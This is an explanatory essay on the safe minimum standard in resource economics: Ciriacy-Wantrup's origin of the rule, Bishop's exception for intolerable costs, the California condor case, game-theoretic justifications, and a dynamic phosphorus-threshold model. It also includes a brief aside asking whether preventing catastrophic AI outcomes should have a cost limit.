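# The safe minimum standard and critical natural capital: protecting what cannot be replaced unless the cost is intolerable

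## What does it mean to protect something unless the cost is intolerable?

The safe minimum standard is a rule from resource economics for choices that could permanently destroy a living resource. It requires a society to keep the resource out of the range where its loss becomes irreversible, unless the social cost of doing so is intolerable. Critical natural capital, a related idea from the debate over sustainability, is the part of nature whose functions are essential and irreplaceable, and which a society must therefore maintain. Both ideas give protecting nature priority over other goods, but the safe minimum standard limits that priority by making an exception for intolerable costs.

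Suppose that an oil field lies under a mountain valley where a species of large bird has its last nesting ground. Drilling would drive the birds from their nests, and they have nowhere else to go. The government owns the land and can lease it to an oil company or leave it alone. *The Economics of Endangered Species*, by the agricultural economist Richard Bishop (1977), compared ways of making such decisions using the example of the California condor, whose last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas. Governments still face such choices. In March 2026 a committee of US officials exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act, according to CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*, although only about 50 Rice's whales remain and all of them live there.

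### Three rules for one valley

Some invented figures make the rules easier to compare. The oil is worth $40 million after extraction costs. The living birds are worth $15 million, mostly from visitors, after the costs of wardens and research. Protecting the valley therefore costs society $25 million, the value of the oil minus the value of the birds.

Cost-benefit analysis means choosing the option with the largest expected benefits minus costs, all measured in one unit, usually money. "Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. In the valley, drilling is worth $40 million and preservation $15 million, so the government drills. A careful analyst would hesitate, because the $15 million leaves things out. Some people would pay to know that the birds exist even if they never go to see them, which economists call existence value. Delaying an irreversible step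 also has value if better information may arrive later, and this is quasi-option value. Bishop wrote that economists had no way to measure either, and reported that John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, who had done the leading work on the subject, advised giving preservation the benefit of the doubt. In the valley, that advice means drilling only if the missing values probably total less than $25 million. This approach still compares total values, so a large enough gain from oil would outweigh the loss of any bird.

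Strict lexical priority works differently. "Lexical" refers to the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. "Azure" comes before "babble" despite its z. A government can rank its options in the same way, putting the species' survival first and money second. No gain in the lower aim can then justify any loss in the higher one. The oil would stay in the ground even if it were worth $40 billion. Money matters only in choosing between plans that are equally good for the birds.

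The best-known rule of this type comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls ranked his principles of justice "in lexical order", so that basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", as quoted in a Pomona College handout. Raising everyone's income would not justify restricting them. Strict priority prevents the first aim from being traded away a little at a time, but it has a drawback when that aim can be achieved to different degrees. If closing every road in the region would raise the birds' chance of survival by one in a million, a government bound by strict priority would have to close the roads.

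A priority with an escape clause avoids that result. The government puts the birds first as long as protecting them costs no more than a set amount, called the cost limit and written K in formulas. The escape clause suspends this priority when the cost passes K. If K is $100 million, the government leaves the valley alone, since protection costs $25 million. If the oil were worth $400 million, protection would cost $385 million and the priority would be suspended.

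| Value of the oil | Net cost of protecting the birds | Cost-benefit analysis | Strict lexical priority | Priority with an escape clause (K = $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none (a gain of $5 million) | protect | protect | protect |
| $40 million | $25 million | drill | protect | protect |
| $400 million | $385 million | drill | protect | escape clause applies |

Homeowners usually buy fire insurance when the premium is small, without working out whether it is a good bet, and may well go without when the premium becomes unaffordable. Bishop used this comparison to explain the safe minimum standard, under which a society pays a modest premium to avoid a loss it cannot measure but may refuse to pay a ruinous one.

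The last cell of the table leaves the valley's fate open because it depends on the fallback rule, which governs the choice once the escape clause has been used. The government might return to cost-benefit analysis, lease the whole valley and let the species die out. It might instead do as much for the birds as $100 million allows, forgoing that much oil around the best nesting cliffs and leasing the rest. The birds may survive only under the second rule, even though the priority and K are the same in both cases. A fallback can also be a procedure. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, quote a proposal by the economists Alan Randall and Michael Farmer that a threat to biodiversity should set off "a serious and searching decision process" before anyone may relax the standard.

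When everyone knows what drilling will do, the escape clause gives the same answer in every row of the table as a cost-benefit analysis that adds $100 million to the value of the birds. The two can differ when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose drilling the $40 million field has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out the species. The cost-benefit analyst counts a tenth of the birds' increased value, $11.5 million, and drills. A government that gives the birds priority considers only whether protecting them costs more than K, and does not drill. Anyone who thinks the size of the risk ought to matter will count this as a defect in the government's rule.

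The added $100 million would be an estimate of what the birds are worth, whereas K is a judgment about what the people who pay can bear. Bishop described the policy issue under the safe minimum standard as how much the present generation is willing to sacrifice, a question he thought economists could inform but not settle. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), he called the level at which costs become excessive a matter of distribution between generations.

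"Bounded lexical priority" describes this pattern, in which one aim comes first until the cost of serving it passes a stated limit. The economists who developed the standard do not use the phrase. Bishop wrote that society should avoid extinction "unless the social costs are unacceptably large", and Robert Berrens, in a 2001 review of the literature, calls the duty conditional. Bishop and Scott prefer "soft constraint". They add that writers on the standard do not always say explicitly whether it should hold no matter what, but suspect that most could imagine circumstances in which society ought to choose extinction.

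James Griffin drew a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. He used "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another, and "discontinuity" for cases where this holds only so long as we have enough of the other. Trumping is strict lexical priority. Discontinuity is close to the bounded kind, but Griffin's condition concerns how much of the lower good people have left, while K concerns how much of it they must give up. A rich country and a poor one could face the same bill for the valley, and the rich one could have enough left afterward while the poor one did not.

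### Why a species and not a car park

The case for applying a safe minimum standard to some goods, but not to others such as car parks, draws on irreversibility, Knightian uncertainty and natural capital.

A loss is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay. Kahn and O'Neill's *Ecological Interaction as a Source of Economic Irreversibility* separates the two cases. Extinction is physically irreversible. Mercury in a lake bed could be dug out, but at so high a price that the damage is economically irreversible. In the paper's most familiar example, farmers overgraze grassland and desert scrub gains the advantage. The scrub stays after the animals are removed because, once established, it keeps crowding out the grass. Small, gradual changes can cause a shift like this, so a warning may not come in time. The safe minimum standard therefore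 applies well before a species is down to its last members. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, the economist who introduced the standard, defined it by a critical zone, the range of depletion below which a decline cannot be reversed at acceptable cost.

A loss that can be reversed is also limited to roughly the cost of reversing it. If a town can rebuild a demolished car park for $2 million, the demolition costs it $2 million and some inconvenience. The loss of a species has no such limit. The decision to leave the oil in the valley can be reversed, because the oil will still be there in fifty years. As Bishop pointed out, the cost of leaving it alone is therefore the cost of delaying production, which can be much less than the oil's full value.

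Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which outcomes cannot be given reliable probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Ciriacy-Wantrup's example of risk was a coin toss, where the mechanism of chance is known. A fire insurer can estimate probabilities almost as reliably from records of how many houses burn each year. No such records exist for what a wild species will be worth to people a century from now. Some American states once paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs as pests, and medical researchers later found the animals useful for detecting bacterial toxins. Bishop and Scott think that people making decisions about species often cannot even list the possible outcomes, a condition they call nescience.

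Without probabilities, an analyst cannot calculate expected costs and benefits. Most environmental economists are less troubled by this than Bishop and Scott, who admit that their profession considers probabilistic methods theoretically superior. An analyst can always use best guesses, which do not have to be large. On assumptions that Bishop and Scott consider generous, David Simpson and Amy Craft put the value of one more species to pharmaceutical research at about $33,000. At that value, the valley's birds would hardly affect the calculation. However, the estimate covers only one use of a species, and it is something like an average, when a few species may turn out to matter enormously and most not at all.

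Natural capital is the stock of natural assets that yields goods and services over time. In a farmer's field, the harvest is the income, and the capital is the soil, including the creatures in it that recycle waste, keep the ground fertile and hold moisture. A farmer who wears out the soil for a few large harvests is living off capital. Fertiliser can make up for part of what the soil used to do, but where nothing can make up for the rest, the soil is critical natural capital. The stock also changes as people's needs and knowledge change. Bishop gives the example of the bison, which was the basis of an economy for the Plains Indians and is now valued for its history and as a source of genes for breeding cattle.

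These rules could apply to more than birds or soil. A catastrophic AI outcome is very large and lasting harm caused by or through AI systems, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Such harm would be irreversible, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. Many people would put preventing it first, which raises the question of whether that priority should have a limit. Without one, they must accept any sacrifice, in medicine, income or anything else, for even a very small reduction in the danger. If they do set a limit, they must say at what cost a government or company may let the danger stand, and what rule applies beyond that point.

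## What did Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop propose?

Ciriacy-Wantrup set out the safe minimum standard in *Resource Conservation* (1952) and wrote that societies should meet it under all conditions. Richard Bishop added an exception for unacceptably large social costs in the 1970s, and most economists who have written about the standard since then have started from his version.

### A floor for resources that renew themselves

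Ciriacy-Wantrup came to the subject from farming. He grew up in Germany, spent his boyhood summers on his grandfather's farm, and studied under professors who treated keeping the soil fertile as part of running a farm. According to Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, Ciriacy-Wantrup became disaffected with Nazi Germany, left on a fellowship and joined the University of California in 1938. He did not think American settlers had been foolish to wear out their soils. With so much land available, he wrote, depleting it had been an economic necessity.

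Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951) explained the book's main ideas to California farmers in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*, published a year before the book. He defined conservation as shifting the use of a resource toward the future, and depletion as shifting it toward the present. Neither is good or bad in itself. A farmer who spends more on saving his soil than the soil will ever return wastes labour and money.

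Ciriacy-Wantrup applied the safe minimum standard to renewable resources with a critical zone. Their supply comes back from year to year, but heavy use in one year can reduce what comes back in the next. If use goes too far, as it did with the passenger pigeon, no breeding stock remains and the supply stops. The rule does not cover sunshine, which nobody can use up, or copper ore, which does not renew itself.

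In a hypothetical lake with 100,000 fish, restoring the stock starts to cost more than anyone would pay once it drops to somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000, though nobody knows the exact point. That range is the critical zone, and the safe minimum standard is to keep the stock above 30,000. The fish might still physically recover from 2,000, but the town would have lost its fishery long before the stock fell that low.

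The position of the zone depends on people as well as fish. Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that economic irreversibility depends on "technology, wants, and social institutions" (quoted in Seidl and Tisdell 2000, *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*). A cheaper hatchery, for example, would move the zone downward. Ciriacy-Wantrup's example was farmland that its owners had abandoned because it seemed too expensive to restore. When crop prices rose, farmers restored some of it. A loss can therefore be irreversible in one decade and reversible in another, which is why Seidl and Tisdell say that deciding what is economically irreversible involves a value judgment, while deciding what is biologically irreversible does not.

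Ciriacy-Wantrup also drew on farming to justify a fixed floor, when economic theory recommended maximising net benefits. A sensible farmer accepts a lower expected profit in exchange for a plan he can change, because the plan with the highest expected profit may bankrupt him if prices go the wrong way. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought a nation should treat its soils and species in the same way, since losing one for good removes options people may need later. He also suggested that some past civilisations had perished because they had become too specialised to adapt, but this is a sweeping claim and the argument about options does not depend on it.

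### Practices, institutions and cost

Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred to state the standard as practices that would keep people out of the critical zone. He thought a single number, such as 30,000 fish in a lake, was usually impractical because the conditions that lead to irreversible decline are so varied and complex. For soil, the practices could include ploughing along the contour of a slope, terracing it or planting it in strips. For a forest, they could include leaving a certain number of seed trees on each acre, and for groundwater, capping wells properly.

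Communities can adapt such rules to local conditions. The rules also work when nobody can locate the threshold, since an inspector can see whether a farmer has terraced a hillside without knowing how much erosion the hillside could survive. Limits on quantity still work where people take only one thing, such as deer or water from a well. But a farm yields many products, and a cap on their total calories would give a farmer no guidance on preventing gullies. Seidl and Tisdell point out that traditional communities often regulate shared resources as Ciriacy-Wantrup recommended. They cite Acheson and Wilson, who argued in a paper on fisheries management that such communities make rules about how members may use a resource, not how much of it they may take.

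Ciriacy-Wantrup sometimes stated the standard as a condition to maintain. In a 1961 paper on water quality, he proposed keeping enough dissolved oxygen in rivers for fish to live. He called this the "fishy" standard and recommended it partly because officials could apply it without putting a money value on clean water.

Once a society had set the standard, Ciriacy-Wantrup required that it be met at the lowest total cost, so anyone proposing a practice had to show that nothing cheaper would achieve the same result. To find cheaper solutions, he looked to institutions, by which he meant things such as property rights, taxes, credit and custom. On western ranges, for example, banks often took cattle as security and set the size of a loan by the number of animals grazing. A rancher who reduced his herd to spare the grass could run into trouble with his lender, even though the cattle on an overgrazed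 range were losing weight and becoming worth less as security. A tax on the value of a farm also encouraged overuse. That value includes profits expected in later years, so the owner is taxed on them every year until they arrive and gains by taking them early. Changing a loan contract or a tax rule might protect more grass than paying for fences, at less cost.

Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the total cost of maintaining the standard to be moderate compared with the possible losses and with what the country already spent on defence and preventing epidemics. He accepted that some of the effort would turn out to be unnecessary, but thought the added safety justified the waste. He also thought that private owners already managed large areas of American farmland, forest and range at or above the standard, so enforcing it would disturb relatively few owners.

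Bishop reports that this expectation applied only when people, not natural processes, caused the threat and society acted before the situation became desperate. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the expectation still holds. They argue that most conservation problems in the 1950s and 1960s were local, whereas today's damage is global and meeting safe minimum standards may cost much more.

### "Under all conditions"

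The 1963 edition of *Resource Conservation*, as Seidl and Tisdell quote it, describes the standard as a level that "should actually be realized under all conditions". Read literally, this is a strict priority that allows no exceptions. The 1951 circular has a softer version, in which the standard "should be striven for under all conditions as the first step". There Ciriacy-Wantrup was saying that a government should first secure the minimum and then consider whether more conservation would be economically worthwhile. That view leaves open what to do if the minimum is ruinously expensive.

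Ciriacy-Wantrup discussed excessive costs only for the individuals who had to bear them. To protect a city's watershed by zoning, a government might have to forbid nearly every use of the land, and he thought this was too great a burden on private owners. In such cases, he wrote, the public must own the land, or a public utility district must own it under close public control. For less extreme cases, he suggested compensating farmers for practices that the law required. In these examples the standard stays in place and someone else pays for it. He did not say there what should happen if the cost were too large for the public as well, but he expected costs to be moderate, so the question would seldom have come up.

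Later writers disagree about whether Ciriacy-Wantrup allowed an exception for unacceptably large costs. Bishop and Scott note that he called the standard "an objective" of conservation policy, and they infer that other objectives could take precedence. Vaughn presents the exception as part of Ciriacy-Wantrup's rule, while Seidl and Tisdell treat it as Bishop's modification. The wording of the book supports Seidl and Tisdell, though it leaves open what Ciriacy-Wantrup would have said about a case he did not expect.

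### Bishop's exception

Ciriacy-Wantrup had described his standard as a relative of minimax, the game theory rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bishop thought that minimax, applied rigidly, led to absurd results. If the condor's extinction could cause a loss of at most $300 million, and preventing it would certainly cost $299,999,999, a society following minimax would pay, even if the $300 million loss were a remote possibility and paying would save at most one dollar. "Obviously to live is to take chances," Bishop wrote. People drive cars, and governments stop spending on defence and public health well before they have removed every danger.

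Minimax also requires knowing that the worst loss is $300 million, and Bishop did not believe anyone could know this about a species. Without the figure, nobody can be certain that protecting the species is the option with the smallest maximum loss.

Both problems shrink when protection is cheap. If saving a species costs $100,000, most people would accept that losing it could, at worst, do more damage than that, and paying would not seem overcautious. If saving it costs $200 million, the same claim is little more than a guess, and a mistake would be expensive. Bishop therefore allowed an exception when the cost was unacceptably large, and he repeated it in his better-known 1978 article.

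In his 1977 paper, Bishop credited the comparison with fire insurance to work that Ciriacy-Wantrup published in 1967 and to a later paper by Ciriacy-Wantrup and William Phillips on the tule elk, a threatened Californian subspecies. In the passage from the later paper that Bishop and Scott quote, the purpose of insurance is to choose premiums and benefits so that "maximum possible losses are minimized". This is still minimax, and the passage doesn't mention the homeowner who turns down an expensive policy. Ciriacy-Wantrup evidently knew about the exception, because Bishop thanked him for his suggestions on a draft of the 1977 paper, but the acknowledgement doesn't show that he agreed with it.

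The comparison with insurance is loose, because an insurer can pay the owner after a fire but nobody can compensate a society for a species it has lost. Spending money to protect the birds is more like fitting sprinklers, which can fail. Bishop acknowledged in a footnote that efforts to save a species might not work, and that he had simplified his discussion by leaving this out.

### Fifty condors

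Bishop applied the rule to the California condor, a vulture with a wingspan of about nine and a half feet. In the mid-1970s only about 50 remained. Settlers and their descendants had shot many of them, some out of curiosity and some in the mistaken belief that condors, which eat only carrion, killed livestock. Farms and towns had replaced much of the open country where the birds found dead deer, elk and cattle. By the time Bishop wrote, public agencies had restricted mineral exploration on condor land, and a proposed water project worth several million dollars had not gone ahead because of the birds.

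He estimated that protecting the condor cost the country about $3 million a year in forgone development, mostly oil in the main nesting area. He thought this was probably too high, because he had assumed oil would stay at about $10 a barrel. If the price rose, the oil in the ground would gain value and waiting would cost less.

For a cost-benefit analysis, he would also have needed to estimate what the condors were worth and to judge benefits that nobody could measure. The safe minimum standard required neither. Protection would cost less than $3 million a year, and the remaining question was whether this was too much for the present generation to bear.

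Bishop said the amount was perhaps one percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum and around one percent of what they spent on cat litter. He concluded that the sacrifice was clearly not large in relative terms, but left society to decide whether it was acceptable, calling this "inherently a social decision".

The chewing-gum comparison is effective but does not help much in setting a limit, because almost any single project looks small beside a whole country's spending. At $300 million a year, the condor would have cost as much as all the gum, and Bishop did not say whether that would be too much. In the terms of the condor's valley, he showed that the cost was below K but did not say what K was.

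The economist Paul O'Connell had objected to an earlier version of the work on related grounds, pointing out that there were many other species to save. At the time, the federal government listed 188 threatened species and subspecies of American mammals, birds and reptiles. Protecting each of them at the condor's price would have cost $564 million a year in total. Bishop replied that the condor was unusual because it nested on land that might hold oil, and that most species should cost much less. He agreed, however, that his version of the standard dealt with one species at a time and that this left important questions open. A society could accept the cost of saving each species and still find the total unacceptable.

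Bishop's $3 million measured only the development that people gave up. He put the true cost lower because he assumed that the condors' measurable benefits exceeded what people spent on looking after them. But restricting development did not stop the decline, and in 1987 wildlife officials captured the last wild condors. Zoos bred them, and their descendants now fly free. Trapping an entire species and breeding it in captivity is expensive, and including that expense could raise the true cost above the value of the forgone oil.

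Bishop wrote that the protective measures were not stabilising the condor population, and that it might already have crossed its critical zone. If it had, then by Ciriacy-Wantrup's definition society had failed to meet the safe minimum standard for the condor, and Bishop was weighing the cost of a rescue.

### What later economists left out

Seidl and Tisdell argue that later economists lost much of the original rule, starting with the critical zone. They write that several authors in the 1990s assumed scientists could calculate the threshold of irreversible decline and people could then use the resource right up to it. In the lake with 100,000 fish, this would mean estimating the threshold at 25,000 and letting the boats fish down to that number. If the true threshold were 28,000, the town would lose its fishery while obeying the rule. Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard of 30,000 includes a margin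 for this kind of error.

Seidl and Tisdell also complain that economists turned the rule into an aid to cost-benefit analysis. They name Rolfe, who saw the standard as a way to flag cases for closer study, and Crowards, who used it to draw attention to costs and benefits that analysts might otherwise overlook. In both versions, a cost-benefit analysis may still determine what happens to the species. Using the standard this way also shifts the burden of proof. As Seidl and Tisdell understand the safe minimum standard, people who want to use a resource must show that doing so is harmless, whereas in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a species without a large measurable value tends to go unprotected.

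They trace this development to Bishop's exception for "unacceptably large" costs, which gave economists something to measure with cost-benefit analysis. Seidl and Tisdell acknowledge that Bishop himself placed the judgment of what is unacceptable outside economics. They want a society to begin where Ciriacy-Wantrup did, by studying the laws, customs and incentives that lead people to deplete a resource. Economists who start with the cost of protection take the bank's loan rules as given and then find that saving the grass is expensive.

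Ciriacy-Wantrup is partly responsible for this. Seidl and Tisdell admit that he was ambiguous about valuing nature in money. Vaughn credits him as the first to suggest studies that ask people what they would pay for a gain or accept as compensation for a loss, a method now common in cost-benefit analysis. Bishop and Scott quote his description of the standard as, in many cases, "the most practical approximation of the social optimum", which suggests that he saw it partly as a substitute for a calculation he could not do. An economist who later found a way to do the calculation could reasonably think that Ciriacy-Wantrup would have approved.

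The complaint about the critical zone is harder to answer, and it applies to Bishop too. In his 1977 paper, a society meets the standard when it avoids extinction, usually by keeping enough animals and habitat. Ciriacy-Wantrup's floor was higher, since he wanted people to stop depletion while recovery was still affordable, and he stated it in terms of what farmers, loggers and hunters do. He expected protection to be cheap because it would start early, when changing a grazing practice or a tax might be enough. Economists who apply the rule to a species with 50 survivors are working with a case in which early action failed or nobody tried it, and such cases are the most likely to need Bishop's exception.

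## Can the safe minimum standard be justified as a rational rule?

Bishop's exception covers cases where protecting a species costs too much, but it does not explain why a society should protect a species at modest cost when a cost-benefit analysis favours drilling. Bishop first looked for the reason in game theory. Later economists tried to derive the standard from ordinary welfare economics, while Alan Randall and Michael Farmer argued that people with very different moral views could all accept the standard.

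### Two games with opposite answers

In a game against nature, a society chooses an option without knowing the state of the world, and a table shows its loss from each option in each state. Minimax picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that the option minimax picks depends on what the society is uncertain about.

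Their two games concern a species that may hold the cure for a disease. Developing its habitat brings a benefit B but wipes out the species. If nobody can cure the disease, it causes a loss L, which is larger than B. The tables below use invented figures of $40 million for B and $300 million for L, and gains appear as negative losses.

In the insurance game, the species certainly holds the cure, but the disease may never come.

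| Insurance game | Disease never comes | Disease comes | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | −B = −40 | L − B = 260 | 260 |
| Protect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A society that protects the species loses nothing in either state, because it has the cure if it needs one, while a society that develops the land may end up $260 million worse off. Protection is therefore the minimax choice, and Bishop's comparison with fire insurance is based on this game.

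In the lottery game, the disease will certainly come but the species may not hold the cure, so protecting the species is like buying a lottery ticket.

| Lottery game | Species holds no cure | Species holds the cure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | L − B = 260 | L − B = 260 | 260 |
| Protect | L = 300 | 0 | 300 |

The worst result is to protect the species and get neither a cure nor the oil money, so the minimax choice is development. Rogers and Sinden (1993) set out both games in *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices*, but their baseline for the lottery is a world that already has the disease. This lowers every entry by $300 million and doesn't change the choice.

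Rogers and Sinden think that neither game captures the problem better. A society usually doesn't know whether a disease will come or whether a given species would cure it. If one table includes both uncertainties, the worst result of protection is a loss of $300 million, when a disease comes that the species does not cure, and the worst result of development is still a loss of $260 million. A society that strictly followed minimax would then choose development and give up the species for any positive B, even one dollar.

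Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the standard, however appealing it was. But Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, still based the standard on minimising the largest possible loss, as long as the social cost was acceptable.

### Regret instead of loss

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, blamed the contradiction on minimax, which counts the whole loss in each state, including the part that no choice could have prevented. In the lottery game, a society that protects a useless species would have suffered the disease whatever it chose, so its mistake cost it only the oil money.

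Palmini proposed the minimax regret rule, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse its result is than the best result available in that state. In the insurance game, if the disease never comes, developing is best, so protecting has a regret of B. If the disease does come, protecting is best, so developing has a regret of L − B. The regrets are the same in the lottery game.

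| Regret in either game | Species turns out not to help | Species provides the cure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 0 | L − B = 260 | 260 |
| Protect | B = 40 | 0 | 40 |

The tables agree because the two games differ only in the state where the species does not help. There, the lottery game adds the $300 million disease loss to both options. Adding the same amount to every option in one state should not change anyone's choice. The mathematician John Milnor called this requirement bonus invariance, and minimax regret satisfies it while minimax does not.

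Protection has the smaller regret when B is less than L − B, which means B is less than half of L. With L at $300 million, the society protects the species as long as development is worth less than $150 million. Palmini noted that the standard therefore depends on the benefits forgone and is not absolute. This is close to Bishop's exception, and it sets the cost limit, K, at half of L.

Minimax regret also reduces, but does not remove, the difficulty that Bishop found in minimax. In his condor example, a society following minimax regret would pay up to half of the possible $300 million loss, so it would still pay $149 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of that loss. When there are only two options, the rule always gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation in which the species has an even chance of providing the cure. Hardly anyone would put the odds that high for an obscure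 beetle. People who have no idea of the odds may find one half no worse than any other figure, but they would then be choosing a probability, which the rule is meant to avoid.

Another weakness of minimax regret, known to decision theorists since the 1950s, is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose that L is $90 million and B is still $40 million. Development has a largest regret of $50 million and protection one of $40 million, so the society protects the species. An engineer then proposes a faster way of drilling that would earn $60 million. It would also destroy a second valuable species, and would leave the society $200 million worse off if the cure were needed. Nobody would choose it under this rule, but it raises the best possible result if the species does not help from $40 million to $60 million. The largest regret of protection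 therefore rises to $60 million, while that of ordinary drilling stays at $50 million, so the society now drills the valley in the ordinary way.

Seidl and Tisdell object more generally that someone has to choose the game and the decision rule, and that both choices involve values. They also point out that the payoffs in the tables are known, whereas a society that cannot estimate L cannot tell whether it exceeds 2B. Palmini's answer is partly procedural, since his rule shifts the burden of argument from people who want to preserve a species to people who want to develop its habitat. That determines who loses when the evidence is missing, but a developer could reasonably ask for the shift to be justified too.

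Rogers and Sinden tried to work around the missing payoff by surveying the public. Loggers in New South Wales wanted to cut 561 hectares of old-growth forest that held 18 rare and threatened species. Preserving the forest would have reduced the sawmills' profit by an estimated $900,000 and eliminated four forestry jobs. Rogers and Sinden asked residents of two nearby towns which loss was greater, the species or the profit and jobs. A majority of those surveyed would give up some regional income to keep the species. The survey measures how people feel about the loss, which matters in a democracy, but the residents could not know any better than a biologist whether one of the 18 species would one day provide a cure for a disease.

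### Experts who disagree

Often the problem is too many estimates. In *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, Richard Woodward and Bishop (1997) considered a policymaker who hears conflicting forecasts and has no reason to trust one expert over another. They drew on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz on choice under complete ignorance.

Suppose three experts predict that drilling in the valley will do little harm and one predicts a disaster. If the policymaker hires two more advisers who repeat the optimistic forecast, she learns nothing new. A sensible rule for choosing under complete ignorance should ignore such repetition, so it cannot depend on how many experts make each forecast or on the average forecast. Arrow and Hurwicz showed that, given some further conditions, only the best and worst results of each option can matter. A policymaker may then reasonably give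 great weight to the worst forecast, even if most experts reject it.

Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions permit caution but do not require it, since a policymaker who looked only at the best result would also satisfy them. They also rule out minimax regret, because they do not let an unchosen third option change the choice between the other two. A pessimistic policymaker who accepts them is left with minimax and faces the lottery game again. The argument is strongest when the policymaker has no reason to prefer one forecast. Usually she has a reason, such as an expert's past record, and most people would think it careless to ignore it.

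### When the standard maximises welfare

Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, kept the usual aim of maximising expected welfare and looked for conditions under which it would lead a regulator to hold a resource at a fixed floor. By their account, nobody had derived the safe minimum standard from this aim before.

In Margolis and Nævdal's model, there is no danger on one side of a threshold and some danger on the other. Crossing the threshold creates a risk of catastrophe but does not itself cause one, and the risk grows as the resource moves further into the dangerous range. One example is phosphorus from farms collecting in a lake, a type of pollution they mention as a case where ecosystems have thresholds. Too much phosphorus may turn the lake permanently green and kill its fish.

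The regulator should hold the lake at the threshold if the yearly loss after a catastrophe, A, is at least

A* = c·r·(r + δ)·(u0 − δx)/λ1 + (c/2)·(u0 − δx)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | loss in every year after the catastrophe, for ever | compared with A* |
| u0 | phosphorus that farms would discharge each year without regulation | enters only through the cut below |
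| x | phosphorus in the lake at the threshold | enters only through the cut below |
| δ | share of the phosphorus that leaves the lake each year | 0.07 |
| u0 − δx | yearly cut needed to keep the lake at the threshold | 1 unit (100 tonnes) |
| c | how quickly cuts become expensive; a yearly cut of q units costs (c/2)q² | 1 ($ million) |
| r | yearly discount rate, by which later costs and benefits count for less | 0.03 |
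| λ1 | how much the first extra units beyond the threshold add to the yearly chance of catastrophe, per unit | 0.01 or 0.001 |

The formula comes from comparing what the farms save by discharging a little more with the harm this may cause. Suppose the lake is at the threshold and the regulator allows one extra unit, once. The farms save c(u0 − δx), which is $1 million. The extra phosphorus washes out at 7 percent a year and the regulator discounts the future at 3 percent, so its discounted total is equivalent to one extra unit in the lake for 1/(0.03 + 0.07) = 10 years. If λ1 is 0.01, each of those years adds one percentage point to the chance of a collapse, or about 10 points in total.

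A collapse costs A every year but ends the need for cuts, which cost (c/2)(u0 − δx)², or half a million dollars a year. The net loss, discounted and added up over all future years, is therefore (A − 0.5)/0.03. The regulator should refuse the extra unit if 10 percent of that loss is at least $1 million, which is true when A is at least $0.8 million a year. The formula gives the same A*.

If λ1 is 0.001, the risk rises a tenth as fast and A* is $3.5 million. A higher discount rate also makes the standard harder to justify. At 7 percent, with λ1 back at 0.01, A* is about $1.5 million. Because A* depends on r, the standard is still open to disputes about how much the future should count, which a simple floor seemed to avoid.

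The standard is attractive in practice because the regulator doesn't need to know the exact damage or probabilities, only minimum values for A and λ1 that satisfy the condition. If she is sure that a dead lake would cost at least $5 million a year and that λ1 is at least 0.001, she can keep to the standard without better estimates. She would need more information to find the best policy when the standard is not optimal. Margolis and Nævdal call her situation true uncertainty in Knight's sense, because she knows only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. But a regulator who has never seen a similar lake collapse may have no grounds for a lower bound above zero, and then she can't check the condition.

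The answer depends heavily on how the risk begins. If λ1 is zero, the risk still grows past the threshold, but the first bit of extra phosphorus adds almost none, while the farms save the full cost of cutting that phosphorus. A* is then infinite, so the regulator should accept some risk however terrible the catastrophe would be and however fast the risk climbs later.

When nobody knows where the threshold is, the risk may often rise only gradually at first. Margolis and Nævdal suggest placing the standard at the lowest possible location of the threshold and recalculating the risk from there, and they say their results then follow. But suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tonnes. A lake with 1,010 tonnes has only a 2 percent chance of having passed it, and by 10 tonnes at most. Averaged over the possible thresholds, the risk therefore starts with a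 slope of zero, so under their own formula the regulator should let the lake go somewhat beyond 1,000 tonnes. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted people to stay out of the whole critical zone because they could not locate the threshold within it. In this model, not knowing the threshold is a reason to go slightly into the zone, unless the danger jumps to a substantial level as soon as the lake passes the threshold.

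The model therefore fits best where the threshold is known and harm rises steeply beyond it. Margolis and Nævdal's example of acidic water fits fairly well, since the risk of large-scale deaths among fish and other life rises rapidly when the pH falls below 4.5. Laws can create such thresholds too. Under the US Clean Air Act, local authorities may lose control over economic development policy if a pollutant exceeds a federal limit. A local regulator might sensibly treat that limit as a safe minimum standard even if a different limit would have been better.

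In 1994, Charles Perrings and David Pearce considered damage that jumps suddenly at a threshold. As Seidl and Tisdell report, they found that maximising net benefits brings economic activity very close to that threshold, and they thought the margin of safety had to come from an ethical judgment about how much risk a society should accept. Likewise, in Margolis and Nævdal's model, the regulator lets phosphorus build up to the threshold and then stops the build-up.

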